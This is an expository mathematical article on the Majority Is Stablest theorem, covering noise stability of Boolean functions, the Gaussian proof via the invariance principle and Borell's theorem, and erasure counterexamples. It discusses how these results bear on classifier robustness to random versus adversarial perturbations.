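# Majority Is Stablest and how far robustness to random noise protects classifiers from adversarial examples

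## Random noise, adversarial changes and functions of many bits

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or the name of an animal to a photograph. Each input is a long list of numbers, so the classifier is a function on a space of many dimensions. For example, a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, which makes it a point in a space of 120,000 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label.

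Inputs to a classifier are usually altered in some way, sometimes by random noise such as grain from a camera sensor. This noise comes from a fixed probability distribution that does not depend on the photograph or the classifier. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone chooses to make the classifier err, after examining the input and often the classifier too. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies this as an "evasion attack". It dates the first examples against linear spam filters to 2004 and the first effective general method against neural networks to 2013, and it notes that stronger attacks soon defeated many published defences.

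The difference between random and adversarial changes is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where a flat boundary separates two labels. If an input lies at distance r from the boundary, an adversary needs a step of length r, perpendicular to the boundary, to reach it. A random step of length L in d dimensions moves the input only about L/√d in that direction, so it has to be roughly √d times as long as the adversary's before it is likely to cross. For the photograph above, √d is about 350. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived this scaling up to constants and found that it predicted the behaviour of then-current image networks well. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to curved boundaries and adds an intermediate "semi-random" case, in which the adversary chooses freely within a randomly drawn subspace.

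The Majority Is Stablest theorem identifies the yes/no functions that best withstand random flips of their input bits when no single bit matters much. Whether it also implies anything about adversarial changes depends heavily on how the terms are defined, so the definitions come first.

### Yes/no functions and random flips

The theorem is about Boolean functions, which take a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and output +1 or −1. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014), the field's main textbook, describes the strings as the corners of an n-dimensional cube and the function as a voting rule that turns n votes into a winner. Three bits are enough to show all the basic notions. The majority function, Maj3, outputs whichever sign occurs more often. A dictator function copies one bit, say the first, and ignores the other two.

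A function is balanced if it gives each answer on half of all inputs. Maj3 and the dictator are both balanced, since each gives +1 on four of the eight strings and −1 on the other four. The rule "output −1 only if all three bits are −1" is not balanced, because it gives +1 on seven strings and −1 on one.

The influence of a coordinate is the probability that flipping that bit of a random input changes the answer. Flipping the first bit changes Maj3 exactly when the other two bits disagree, which happens half the time, so each of its three bits has influence 1/2. The dictator's chosen bit has influence 1, and the other bits have influence 0. Under the lopsided rule, a bit matters only when the other two are both −1, so each bit has influence 1/4.

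To model random noise, we draw a string x uniformly at random and make a copy y by flipping each bit independently with probability ε, the flip rate. Each bit and its noisy version then have correlation ρ = 1 − 2ε, which is the average of their product. A flip rate of 0.1 gives ρ = 0.8. At a flip rate of 1/2, ρ = 0 and the copy carries no information about the original. O'Donnell also describes this noise as a clerk misrecording votes. The clerk records each vote correctly with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with a coin toss. At ρ = 0.8, the clerk tosses a coin for a fifth of the votes, but half of those tosses match the original vote, so the flip rate is again 0.1.

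Noise stability is the average of f(x)·f(y), where x is a random input and y is its noisy copy. The disagreement rate is the probability that f(x) and f(y) differ. Since the product is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ, the disagreement rate equals (1 − noise stability)/2.

A quarter of all inputs to Maj3 are unanimous. At a flip rate of 0.1, the winner changes on these inputs with probability 0.028, since at least two bits must flip. The rest are split two to one, and the winner changes on them with probability 0.172. The weighted average is 0.136, so the noise stability is 0.728. The dictator changes its answer only when its own bit flips, so its disagreement rate is 0.1 and its noise stability is 0.8.

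(The names vary between authors. O'Donnell calls the disagreement rate "noise sensitivity", whereas Wigderson (2017), in *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics*, attaches that name to the average product, so that a high "sensitivity" there means a stable function.)

A different route to these numbers goes through the Fourier expansion, which writes a Boolean function as a polynomial in its bits with no bit squared. Every function has exactly one such polynomial, and for majority it is

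Maj3(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Write f̂(S) for the coefficient on the product of the bits in a set S, and |S| for the number of bits in S. The squared coefficients always add up to 1 (here, four quarters). Now hold x fixed and add noise. Each noisy bit averages ρ times the original bit, and the bits are independent, so a product of |S| noisy bits averages ρ^|S| times the original product. Over random inputs two different products are uncorrelated, so all the cross terms vanish and what remains is

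noise stability = Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S)², summed over all sets S.

For Maj3 this gives ¾ρ + ¼ρ³, which is 0.728 at ρ = 0.8 and matches the hand count. Rothvoss (2025), in lecture notes also titled *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, describes noise as damping terms more strongly the more bits they multiply together, so a function is stable when most of its squared weight is on small sets. The influence of a bit is the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets S that contain it. For the first bit of Maj3, that is ¼ + ¼ = ½.

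### The Gaussian version, and three ways to measure a change

Pixels are not bits, and much of the theory has a continuous twin. Let x be a vector of n independent standard Gaussian numbers (bell-curve draws with mean 0 and variance 1), let z be a fresh vector of the same kind, and set

y = ρx + √(1−ρ²)·z.

Each coordinate of y has variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, so the noisy copy follows the same distribution as the original, and matching coordinates have correlation ρ, as with bits. The two cases agree because the Gaussian pair is a limit of scaled sums of bits. O'Donnell obtains it by adding up M random bits, dividing by √M, doing the same with their noisy copies, and letting M grow. Noise stability is still defined as the average of f(x)·f(y).

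Tests of image classifiers usually add Gaussian noise without shrinking the image first, as y = x + σz, so the noisy images are more spread out than the clean ones. A result about Gaussian noise with shrinking must be adapted before it applies to noise without shrinking, and vice versa.

Three distances are commonly used to measure the size of a change. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the change, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the Hamming distance is the number of coordinates that change. These can differ greatly for the same change. Shifting each of 10,000 coordinates by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 and a Hamming distance of 10,000, while shifting a single coordinate by 1 gives a value of 1 for all three. On strings of ±1 bits, flipping k bits gives a Hamming distance of k and an ℓ2 distance of 2√k. The ℓ∞ distance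 is 2 if any bits flip, regardless of how many, so it indicates only whether the string changed.

Flipping bits at rate ε changes about εn of them. The typical ℓ2 distance moved is √(2(1−ρ)n), as it is for the Gaussian noise above. With 10,000 bits and a flip rate of only 1%, noise changes about 100 bits and moves the input a distance of about 20. Any comparison with an adversary has to state whether the adversary's budget is about that size or much smaller.

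### When does an attack count as a success?

Let h(x) be the classifier's label for an input x and c(x) the true label, and suppose an adversary replaces x with a nearby x′. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different criteria for success in the literature, depending on what one compares h(x′) with:

- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The new input is one that the classifier gets wrong.
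- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's label is no longer what it was.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's label differs from the true label of the original input.

Each criterion gives two measures. The adversarial risk at budget r is the probability that a random input has a successful x′ within distance r. The robustness is the average distance from a random input to the nearest successful x′.

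The criteria can disagree even on three-bit inputs. Suppose the true label is Maj3 and the classifier is the dictator that copies the first bit. On the input (+1, +1, −1), the classifier is correct. Flipping the first bit changes both the classifier's label and the true label to −1. The prediction has changed and now differs from the original input's true label, so the attack succeeds under the other two criteria, but it fails under the error-region criterion because the classifier is still correct. Flipping the second bit instead changes the true label to −1 while the classifier's label stays at +1, so the attack succeeds only under the error-region criterion.

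All three criteria coincide if the classifier is right on the original input and the true label does not change within the adversary's budget. If only the second assumption holds, the error-region and corrupted-instance criteria still agree. Both assumptions are often reasonable for tiny changes to photographs, since a person sees the same animal before and after. The second can easily fail for strings of bits. If h is a perfect classifier, identical to c, the error region is empty and no attack can succeed under the error-region criterion. But if both functions are Maj3 and the adversary can flip one bit, the adversarial risk under the other two criteria is 3/4, because every input that is not unanimous is one flip away from the opposite answer.

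Different definitions of robustness can also give very different results in ordinary learning problems. Diochnos and colleagues studied conjunctions, rules that return "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is on. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists those 5 plus 95 unnecessary ones. A random input has about half of the 100 bits off, so changing the learned rule's prediction takes about 50 flips on average. Entering the error region takes at most 6 on average, because switching on the 5 bits in the true rule makes the correct answer "yes", while the learned rule almost surely still returns "no". Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error region should be the default definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees an actual mistake.

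That choice is hard to apply in practice because true labels for altered inputs are usually unavailable. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance criterion for this reason. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, instead count only "consistent" attacks, which leave the true rule's score for the input unchanged. When the true rule and the classifier are both linear, a consistent attack must move parallel to the true boundary. In ℓ2 distance, it must travel 1/sin θ times as far as an unrestricted attack, where θ is the angle between the two rules' weight vectors. An angle of 30 degrees doubles the distance, and if the two rules agree perfectly, no consistent attack exists. The distance an unrestricted attack needs does not depend on the true rule.

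Noise stability compares f(x) with f(y) without using a true label, so the disagreement rate is a random-noise version of prediction change. A theorem about noise stability can limit how stable a classifier's predictions are. To study the classifier's mistakes, one has to apply the same tools to the error region.

### What every claim has to specify

A statement that some classifier is robust, or that none can be, has little content until it answers three questions.

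Proofs tend to model data as uniform bits, Gaussian vectors or points on a high-dimensional sphere, because the geometry of those spaces is well understood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that real data may lie closer to a structured manifold, a curved surface of far fewer dimensions, than to a uniform sphere. Diochnos and colleagues say that their limits for uniform bits do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

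Random noise may flip bits or add Gaussian values, and it may or may not affect each coordinate independently. Its strength matters as much as its kind, in particular whether the flip rate stays fixed as the number of bits grows.

To specify an adversary, one must state the distance, the budget, the criterion of success and what the adversary knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the whole system, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than submit inputs and see the results. The definitions of Diochnos and colleagues require only that a successful x′ exist, and finding it might be computationally infeasible even for an attacker who knows the whole system. A proof that such points exist near most inputs may therefore overstate the practical danger. Proving that none exists within a given distance, however, rules out success by any attacker who stays within that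 distance, whatever the attacker knows.

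## Majority, dictator and parity under random bit flips

The simplest test case is uniform random bits with independent flips and no adversary. Which balanced function then changes its answer least often?

With no further condition, the answer is the dictator, and the proof takes two lines. A balanced function averages 0, so its Fourier expansion has no constant term and every set S in the sum contains at least one bit. For such sets ρ^|S| is at most ρ, and the squared coefficients add up to 1, so

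noise stability = Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S)² ≤ ρ · Σ f̂(S)² = ρ.

The disagreement rate is therefore at least (1 − ρ)/2 = ε. As O'Donnell points out, only dictators and their negations attain this minimum. Equality requires all the weight to be on single bits, so f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. Flipping bit i changes this sum by 2|aᵢ|, but a function with values ±1 can only change by 0 or 2. Each aᵢ is then 0 or ±1, and since their squares add up to 1, exactly one is nonzero.

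So the unconditional lower bound is low, and the functions that reach it depend on only one input bit. The Majority Is Stablest theorem gives the lower bound for functions in which no single bit has much influence.

### The statement

Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved the theorem in the following form. (They write ε for the permitted error. Here ε is the flip rate, so the error is η.)

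Let 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1 and η > 0. Then there is a threshold τ > 0 such that every function f from {−1, 1}ⁿ to [−1, 1] with average 0 and all influences at most τ satisfies

noise stability of f at ρ ≤ (2/π) arcsin ρ + η.

The theorem covers functions with values between −1 and 1 as well as yes/no functions. A value of 0.4, for example, can stand for a randomized answer that is +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise. The influence of a bit is the average variance that remains when every other bit is fixed, which agrees with the earlier definition for yes/no functions.

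The threshold τ depends only on the noise level, set by ρ, and the error. Once τ is chosen, the bound holds for every function that meets the threshold, on any number of bits n. Although n does not appear in the bound, it cannot be small. The influences of a balanced yes/no function add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/n or more, and no such function on fewer than 1/τ bits can meet the threshold. A different ρ may need a different τ, so one cannot fix τ and then let the noise shrink to zero.

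The condition limits the largest influence of any bit, not the average influence. In a majority of 1,001 bits, each bit has an influence of about 0.025. A dictator on the same bits has an average influence of only 0.001, but it fails the condition because one bit has an influence of 1.

Majority is stablest only up to the error η. O'Donnell shows that majority's noise stability falls as the (odd) number of voters grows. A rule that discards two of 1,001 votes and takes the majority of the other 999 is therefore slightly more stable than the full majority, and its influences are almost as low. The theorem rules out improvements that stay large as the influences go to 0.

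### Where the conjecture came from

The need for such a bound arose in two 2002 papers. In one, Gil Kalai studied three-candidate elections that compare each pair of candidates using the same two-candidate rule f. The results can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If voters choose among the six possible rankings at random and f treats the two candidates alike, the probability of avoiding a cycle is exactly ¾ + ¾ · (noise stability of f at ρ = 1/3). A dictator has stability 1/3 and never produces a cycle. Majority avoids one about 91.2% of the time when there are many voters. Kalai conjectured that no rule giving all voters the same role does better, but he could prove only an upper bound of 91.9%.

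In the other paper, the computer scientist Subhash Khot needed a bound on the stability of low-influence functions to show that certain optimization problems are hard even to approximate. Khot and co-authors then stated the conjecture formally in 2004, in work on Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best-known efficient method, by Goemans and Williamson, guarantees about 87.8% of the optimum. Khot and co-authors showed that any better guarantee is computationally intractable if both Majority Is Stablest and the Unique Games Conjecture, a hypothesis about the hardness of a related problem, are true. Mossel and colleagues proved Majority Is Stablest, which left the Unique Games Conjecture as the only one of the two still assumed and also settled Kalai's voting question.

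### Majority's disagreement rate

The number (2/π) arcsin ρ in the theorem is the limit of majority's own noise stability as the number of bits grows. O'Donnell derives it from the central limit theorem. Let x be a random string and y its noisy copy, and add up the votes in each:

S = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n and T = (y₁ + … + yₙ)/√n.

Majority's outputs before and after the bit flips are the signs of S and T, the scaled sums used earlier to get from bits to the Gaussian version of the noise. For large n, S and T therefore behave like two standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ.

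It remains to find how often two such variables have opposite signs. Draw two arrows of length 1 in the plane, with an angle θ between them such that cos θ = ρ. Take a random Gaussian point g in the plane and project it onto each arrow. The two projections are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, so they can stand in for S and T. Their signs differ exactly when g falls into one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. The direction of g is uniform around the circle, so this happens with probability 2θ/2π, and

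majority's disagreement rate → θ/π = arccos(ρ)/π.

This corresponds to a noise stability of (2/π) arcsin ρ. (The method of Goemans and Williamson gives every node of the network an arrow and splits the arrows by a random plane, so it cuts a link with the same probability θ/π. This is how the two problems come to share a formula.)

When ε is small, substituting ρ = 1 − 2ε and cos θ ≈ 1 − θ²/2 gives an angle θ of about 2√ε and a disagreement rate of about (2/π)√ε, or 0.64√ε. The rate scales with √ε because elections are usually close. The winning margin among n random votes is typically around √n. Noise flips about εn votes, each of which moves the margin by 2 in a random direction, for a total shift of around 2√(εn). The winner can change only if the original margin was no larger than that, which happens with probability proportional to √(εn)/√n = √ε.

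Parity, at the other extreme, multiplies all the bits together, so flipping any one bit reverses its answer and every influence is 1. Its noise stability is ρⁿ. For 1,000 bits at a flip rate of 1%, ρ is 0.98 and the stability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the noisy answer is essentially independent of the original.

Disagreement rates for functions of about 1,000 bits:

| Flip rate ε | Correlation ρ | Dictator | Majority | Parity |
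|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 1% | 6.4% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 5% | 14.4% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 10% | 20.5% | 50% |

The majority column gives the limit as the number of bits grows. With 1,001 bits, the exact rates are lower by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The approximation (2/π)√ε gives 6.4%, 14.2% and 20.1%, which is still close at a flip rate of 10%.

O'Donnell proves that majority's limit also holds for every balanced weighted vote, sign(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ), in which no single weight dominates. If the squared weights sum to 1 and no weight exceeds δ in size, the noise stability differs from (2/π) arcsin ρ by at most a constant times δ/√(1 − ρ²). If a linear classifier on random bits has its boundary through the centre and its weights well spread, random flips therefore change its output almost exactly as often as they change majority's.

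### Two floors: ε and √ε

The theorem makes majority's disagreement rate an approximate lower bound for balanced functions with sufficiently low influences. Mossel and colleagues show that when the flip rate ε is small, the disagreement rate is at least (2/π − o(1))√ε, where o(1) vanishes as ε goes to 0, provided that every influence is below a threshold that shrinks very quickly with ε. Khot's paper had relied on an earlier theorem by Jean Bourgain, which gives nearly the same power of ε but not the constant.

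At a flip rate of 1%, the low-influence floor is about six times the unconditional one, and at 0.01% it is about 64 times as high. So if each bit has little enough influence on a balanced classifier of random bits, the classifier must change its prediction on at least about 6.4% of inputs when 1% of the bits flip, however it was trained. This limits how stable its predictions can be under noise, but it doesn't limit their accuracy.

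The stronger lower bound on the disagreement rate requires every bit to have low influence. For example, the majority of three chosen bits in a 1,000-bit string has a disagreement rate of only 1.5% at a flip rate of 1%. Each of those three bits has an influence of 1/2 no matter how many irrelevant bits are added, so the theorem does not apply to this function at any n.

The square-root law also fails for a fixed number of bits once the noise is weak enough. A function's disagreement rate is at most ε times the sum of its influences, which is about 25 for a majority of 1,001 bits. At a flip rate of 0.01%, about nine strings in ten have no flipped bits, and the disagreement rate is at most 0.25%, well below the 0.64% that the square-root law predicts. The theorem still holds, because it requires a smaller τ, and hence more bits, when the noise is this weak.

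### When one answer is more common

The theorem must restrict how balanced the answers are, because a constant function never changes its answer. Mossel and colleagues also prove a version for functions that answer "yes" on any fixed share μ of inputs. This version replaces majority with a threshold rule that answers "yes" if at least k of the n bits are +1, with k chosen to bring the share of "yes" answers as close to μ as possible. Among functions with low influences and the same μ, none is more stable than this rule, up to an error that goes to zero as the influences do. The result also holds for coordinates other than fair coin tosses, as long as they are independent and have finitely many possible values, none of them too rare.

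The limit again comes from a pair of Gaussians. Let t be the level that a standard Gaussian stays below with probability μ, and let Λ be the probability that two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ both stay below t. The input and its noisy copy both receive "yes" with probability at most about Λ. A change from "yes" to "no" therefore has probability at least about μ − Λ, and so does a change in the other direction, which puts the floor on disagreement at 2(μ − Λ). For weak noise this is approximately

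(2/π)√ε · e^(−t²/2),

which is the balanced formula multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the answers become more lopsided.

The rarer an answer is, the less reliably it survives the noise. If a function answers "yes" on a tenth of all inputs, t is about −1.28. At a flip rate of 1%, its floor is about 2.8%, less than half of the 6.4% for a balanced function. But half of those changes are from "yes" to "no", and they all fall on the tenth of inputs that were "yes". About 14% of the "yes" inputs therefore change their answer, compared with 6.4% in the balanced case.

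Without the influence condition, the two-line argument above still gives a lower bound of 4εμ(1 − μ), which is only 0.36% for the same function.

### Erased bits instead of flipped ones

Results from 2025 and 2026 on erasures show fairly precisely how much of this depends on the noise being random flips. In the erasure model, each bit survives with probability p and is otherwise replaced by a visible blank. In the voting example, the clerk now marks some votes as missing instead of replacing them with coin tosses. An observer sees what is left and tries to guess f(x), the answer for the complete string.

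Let m be the average of f over all ways of filling in the blanks. The best guess is the sign of m, which is correct with probability (1 + |m|)/2, so the natural score for a function is the average of |m| over random inputs and random erasures. Ivanisvili and Xie (2025), in *Counterexample to majority optimality in NICD with erasures*, point out that this is close to the flip model, where noise stability at ρ = p is the same average with m² in place of |m|.

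This difference changes which function scores higher. For a dictator, m is ±1 if its bit survives and 0 if it does not, so both averages equal p. For majority, m often takes values in between, which squaring shrinks. As the number of bits grows, majority's erasure score tends to (2/π) arcsin √p, which is larger than p whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.4, the dictator scores 0.400 and majority approaches 0.436. Under flips, no balanced function scores higher than the dictator at any noise level.

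O'Donnell and John Wright proved in 2012 that the dictator is the best balanced function when more than half the bits survive. They conjectured that majority is best when fewer than half survive, for every odd n. Ivanisvili and Xie refuted the conjecture with an example that OpenAI's model GPT-5 Pro found while working through a public list of open problems. Up to relabelling, the function has two heavy bits and three light ones. If the heavy bits agree, they decide the answer, and otherwise the majority of the light bits does. At p = 0.4 it scores 0.43024, against 0.42904 for the majority of five bits, so the observer guesses right 71.51% of the time instead of 71.45%. Ivanisvili and Xie's formulas for the two scores imply that the new function scores higher whenever p is between about 0.28 and 0.5.

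Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi (2026), in *When Majority Fails*, extended the failure to every odd n from 5 upwards. Their function agrees with majority on all but two inputs. One is a string in which a fixed set of (n + 1)/2 bits are +1 and the rest are −1, and the other is the same string with every sign flipped. Both have a majority of just one bit, and on both the function outputs the minority value. It beats majority whenever p lies between roughly 4/n² and 1/2. Majority is still the best balanced function when p is below about 2/n², but the expected number of surviving bits is then below about 2/n, so almost every string arrives with no surviving bits.

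The advantage, however, is smaller than 1/2ⁿ⁻², which for 101 bits is about 10⁻³⁰. The five-bit function also does worse than a majority of many bits, whose score at p = 0.4 is close to 0.436. Kamath and colleagues therefore propose a corrected conjecture that when p is below 1/2, no balanced function of any number of bits scores more than (2/π) arcsin √p. Elchanan Mossel had already extended the Majority Is Stablest proof to give this bound, up to a vanishing error, for functions with low influences. The claim that fails under erasures is that majority is exactly optimal for a given number of bits.

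The same function gives the clearest evidence that the ranking of two functions by robustness can depend on whether bits are silently flipped or visibly erased. Kamath and colleagues show that, with five bits and 40% of them surviving erasure, reversing majority's answer on those two inputs raises the score by 0.0012. With a flip rate of 40%, the same change raises the disagreement rate by exactly that amount, which makes the function less stable. This also disproves a 1999 conjecture of Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm that majority is the *least* stable of all balanced half-spaces under flips.

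## Why majority wins, and how large the dimension must be

The Majority Is Stablest theorem guarantees that some threshold τ on the influences is low enough, but it does not state the value of τ. A photograph classifier has a fixed number of inputs, so whether the theorem applies to it depends on that value, which has to come from the proof. Mossel and colleagues translate the problem from bits to Gaussian vectors, solve it with a theorem that Christer Borell proved in 1985, and translate the answer back to bits.

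### Gaussian numbers in place of bits

A Boolean function is defined only on bits, but its Fourier expansion is a polynomial, which can be evaluated at any real numbers. With Gaussian inputs, for example, Maj3 becomes ½g₁ + ½g₂ + ½g₃ − ½g₁g₂g₃. The formula for noise stability, Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S)², relies only on the coefficients and on different products being uncorrelated. Different products of independent standard Gaussians are also uncorrelated, so the polynomial has exactly the same noise stability with Gaussian inputs as with bits.

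The range of values does change, since the polynomial equals +1 or −1 on bits but can be arbitrarily large on Gaussian inputs. This matters because Borell's theorem covers only bounded functions. For example, the dictator's polynomial x₁ becomes g₁, which lies outside the interval from −1 to 1 about 32% of the time. Cutting its values off at ±1 lowers their average square from 1 to 0.52 and lowers the noise stability with it, so bounding the cut-off function's stability does little to bound the dictator's.

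For a function with low influences, the proof shows that Gaussian inputs rarely push the polynomial far outside the interval. This takes three steps.

Terms that multiply many inputs are the hardest to control, so the proof first damps them by smoothing f. Let T_r f(x) be the average of f over noisy copies of x with correlation r. Averaging keeps the values between −1 and 1 and multiplies the coefficient of each set S by r^|S|. With r = 1 − γ and a small γ, terms with few inputs hardly change, while terms with very many inputs almost vanish. The smoothed function has the same stability at ρ′ = ρ/(1 − γ)² as f has at ρ, so smoothing amounts to a small change in the noise level.

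**Hypercontractivity.** For a random quantity Z, write ‖Z‖_q for the q-th root of the average of |Z|^q. A higher q gives more weight to rare large values, so ‖Z‖₄ is always at least ‖Z‖₂. The Bonami–Beckner inequality, which Aline Bonami and William Beckner proved independently in the 1970s, gives a bound in the other direction once noise has smoothed the function:

‖T_r f‖_q ≤ ‖f‖₂ for q ≥ 2 and 0 ≤ r ≤ 1/√(q − 1).

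It holds for any number of bits, and with the same constants for these polynomials in Gaussian numbers. Now take q = 4 and a polynomial Q of degree d, meaning that no term multiplies more than d inputs. Undoing the smoothing costs a factor of at most 3^(d/2), which gives

average of Q⁴ ≤ 9^d · (average of Q²)².

A low-degree polynomial therefore cannot be nearly zero on almost all inputs and huge on the rest. For example, if a polynomial of degree 2 equals 1 on a nonzero fraction p of inputs and 0 elsewhere, the inequality becomes p ≤ 81p², so p is at least 1/81.

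Mossel and colleagues then replace the bits with Gaussians one at a time, as in a classical proof of the central limit theorem. For bit i, they split the polynomial into the terms that do not contain the bit and a remainder R of terms that do. They apply a smooth test function to the polynomial and expand the result in powers of R. A random bit and a standard Gaussian both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, so the expansions before and after the swap agree up to the third power. The difference is at most a constant times the average of R⁴. Hypercontractivity bounds this average by 9^d times the square of the average of R², and the average of R² is the influence of bit i.

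For a polynomial of degree d and variance at most 1, the influences add up to at most d. If none exceeds τ, their squares add up to at most dτ, and all n swaps together cost no more than

d · 9^d · τ / 12,

multiplied by a bound on the test function's fourth derivative. The number of bits has dropped out. With suitable test functions this becomes the invariance principle: for a degree-d polynomial with variance 1 and influences of at most τ,

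|P[Q(x) ≤ t] − P[Q(g) ≤ t]| ≤ C · d · τ^(1/(8d)) for every t,

where x is a string of random bits, g is a Gaussian vector and C is a constant. For d = 1 this is a version of the central limit theorem, but the bound weakens quickly as the degree grows. That is why the function needs smoothing first. The proof cuts the smoothed polynomial off at a degree proportional to log(1/τ), applies the principle below the cut-off and uses the damping above it.

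### Borell's theorem

After these steps, the Gaussian values lie almost entirely between −1 and 1, so truncating them to that range barely changes the stability. The result is a bounded function of a Gaussian vector, and Borell's theorem gives the most stable such function.

Let X and Y be standard Gaussian vectors whose matching coordinates have correlation ρ between 0 and 1. Borell proved that, among all sets A with a given probability, the probability that X and Y both land in A is greatest when A is a half-space. For balanced functions, noise stability is therefore at most (2/π) arcsin ρ, the value that majority approaches on bits. Mossel and colleagues extend the bound to functions with intermediate values, apply it at ρ′, and then return to ρ, which loosens the bound by about γ/(1 − ρ).

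Borell's own argument was difficult. Mossel and Neeman (2018), in *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability*, give a new proof and describe several others. One, by Guy Kindler and Ryan O'Donnell, covers only balanced sets and certain noise levels, but it takes only a few lines. Start with two independent Gaussian vectors g and h, and turn from one to the other in k equal steps:

g_j = cos(jπ/2k) · g + sin(jπ/2k) · h, for j = 0, 1, …, k.

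Each g_j is a standard Gaussian vector, and neighbours have correlation cos(π/(2k)). A balanced function gives g and h different answers half the time, and when they differ, the answer must change in at least one of the k steps. Every step has the same probability of changing the answer, so that probability is at least 1/(2k). This bound equals θ/π, where θ = π/(2k) is the angle between neighbours, and a half-space attains it exactly. With eight steps, the correlation is 0.981, which corresponds to a flip rate of 0.96%. The disagreement rate is then at least 1/16, or 6.25%.

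A string of bits can't be rotated steadily like this. Each round of independent flips multiplies the correlation with the starting string by ρ. At a flip rate of 1%, the correlation takes 114 rounds to fall to 0.1, whereas eight Gaussian steps of about the same size bring it to exactly zero. The same argument therefore gives a much smaller lower bound for bits.

### Why the dictator's advantage exists only for bits

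Borell's theorem needs no condition on influences. In Gaussian space, the sign of one coordinate and the sign of the sum of all coordinates each define a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The Gaussian distribution looks the same from every direction, so a rotation turns one rule into the other without changing its stability. At ρ = 0.98, each rule gives different answers on an input and its noisy copy 6.4% of the time.

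On bits, the dictator's rate at that noise level is 1%. A Gaussian coordinate is often close to zero, where a little noise can change its sign. A bit is always at distance 1 from zero, so the dictator never has a near-tie that a little noise could reverse, as majority sometimes does.

Mossel and colleagues also explain this by replacing each Gaussian input with the sum of N independent standard Gaussians divided by √N. The scaled sum is again a standard Gaussian, so the function's values keep the same distribution, but increasing N makes its influences as small as one likes. A limit on influences therefore cannot rule out any level of stability in Gaussian space. This replacement fails for bits because a scaled sum of several bits is not a bit.

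### The error at image size

The theorem's error has two sources. Smoothing costs about γ/(1 − ρ), and the passage to Gaussians costs τ^(cγ) for some small constant c. A larger γ raises the first and lowers the second. With the best balance, the proof gives

noise stability ≤ (2/π) arcsin ρ + (C/(1 − ρ)) · log log(1/τ) / log(1/τ).

This error shrinks slowly because the logarithm of 1/τ grows very slowly and the influences in a majority vote shrink only like √(2/(πn)) (O'Donnell 2014, *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*).

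A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and one of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose that each value were a random bit, and that a classifier's influences were as low as majority's:

| | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of each bit, τ | 0.0144 | 0.0021 |
| log(1/τ) | 4.24 | 6.19 |
| log log(1/τ) / log(1/τ) | 0.34 | 0.29 |

At a flip rate of 1%, majority's limiting stability is 0.872. No function's stability exceeds 1, so the bound rules nothing out unless the error is below 0.13. The error must be below 0.11 to improve on the elementary bound for balanced functions, ρ = 0.98. The ratios in the table are more than twice either threshold, and they leave out both C, which has no published value, and the factor 1/(1 − ρ), which is 50 at this flip rate.

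Even if C were 1 and that factor were absent, the bound would exclude nothing until n reached nearly 10²², and it would not improve on the elementary bound until n was about 10²⁸. The error is also four times as large for functions with values ±1, because Mossel and colleagues derive it for functions with values between 0 and 1. Their theorem covers inputs with more than two possible values, but the error grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the probability of the rarest value. For pixels with 256 equally likely brightness levels, the error is eight times as large as for fair bits.

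The proof fails for these images because smoothing removes too little of the high-degree terms. For a test function whose fourth derivative is at most 1, the swap error d · 9^d · τ/12 passes 1 at degree 3 for the smaller image and degree 4 for the larger, so smoothing would have to remove nearly everything above degree 2 or 3. But ρ/(1 − γ)² must stay below 1, so γ can be at most about 0.01 when ρ is 0.98. With that γ, a term that multiplies four bits keeps 92% of its squared weight after smoothing.

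Some deterioration under weak noise is unavoidable. Kamath and colleagues compare majority with other monotone functions, in which changing a vote from −1 to +1 never changes the result from +1 to −1. When the flip rate is small enough compared with 1/n², majority is the least stable monotone function. Noise that weak rarely flips more than one vote, and majority is the monotone function most sensitive to single flips.

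### Do later proofs give a better rate?

In *Majority is Stablest*, De, Mossel and Neeman (2012) gave a proof that works entirely with bits, by induction on the number of bits. It uses hypercontractivity but neither the invariance principle nor Borell's theorem. The main difficulty was finding a statement that carries over from n − 1 bits to n.

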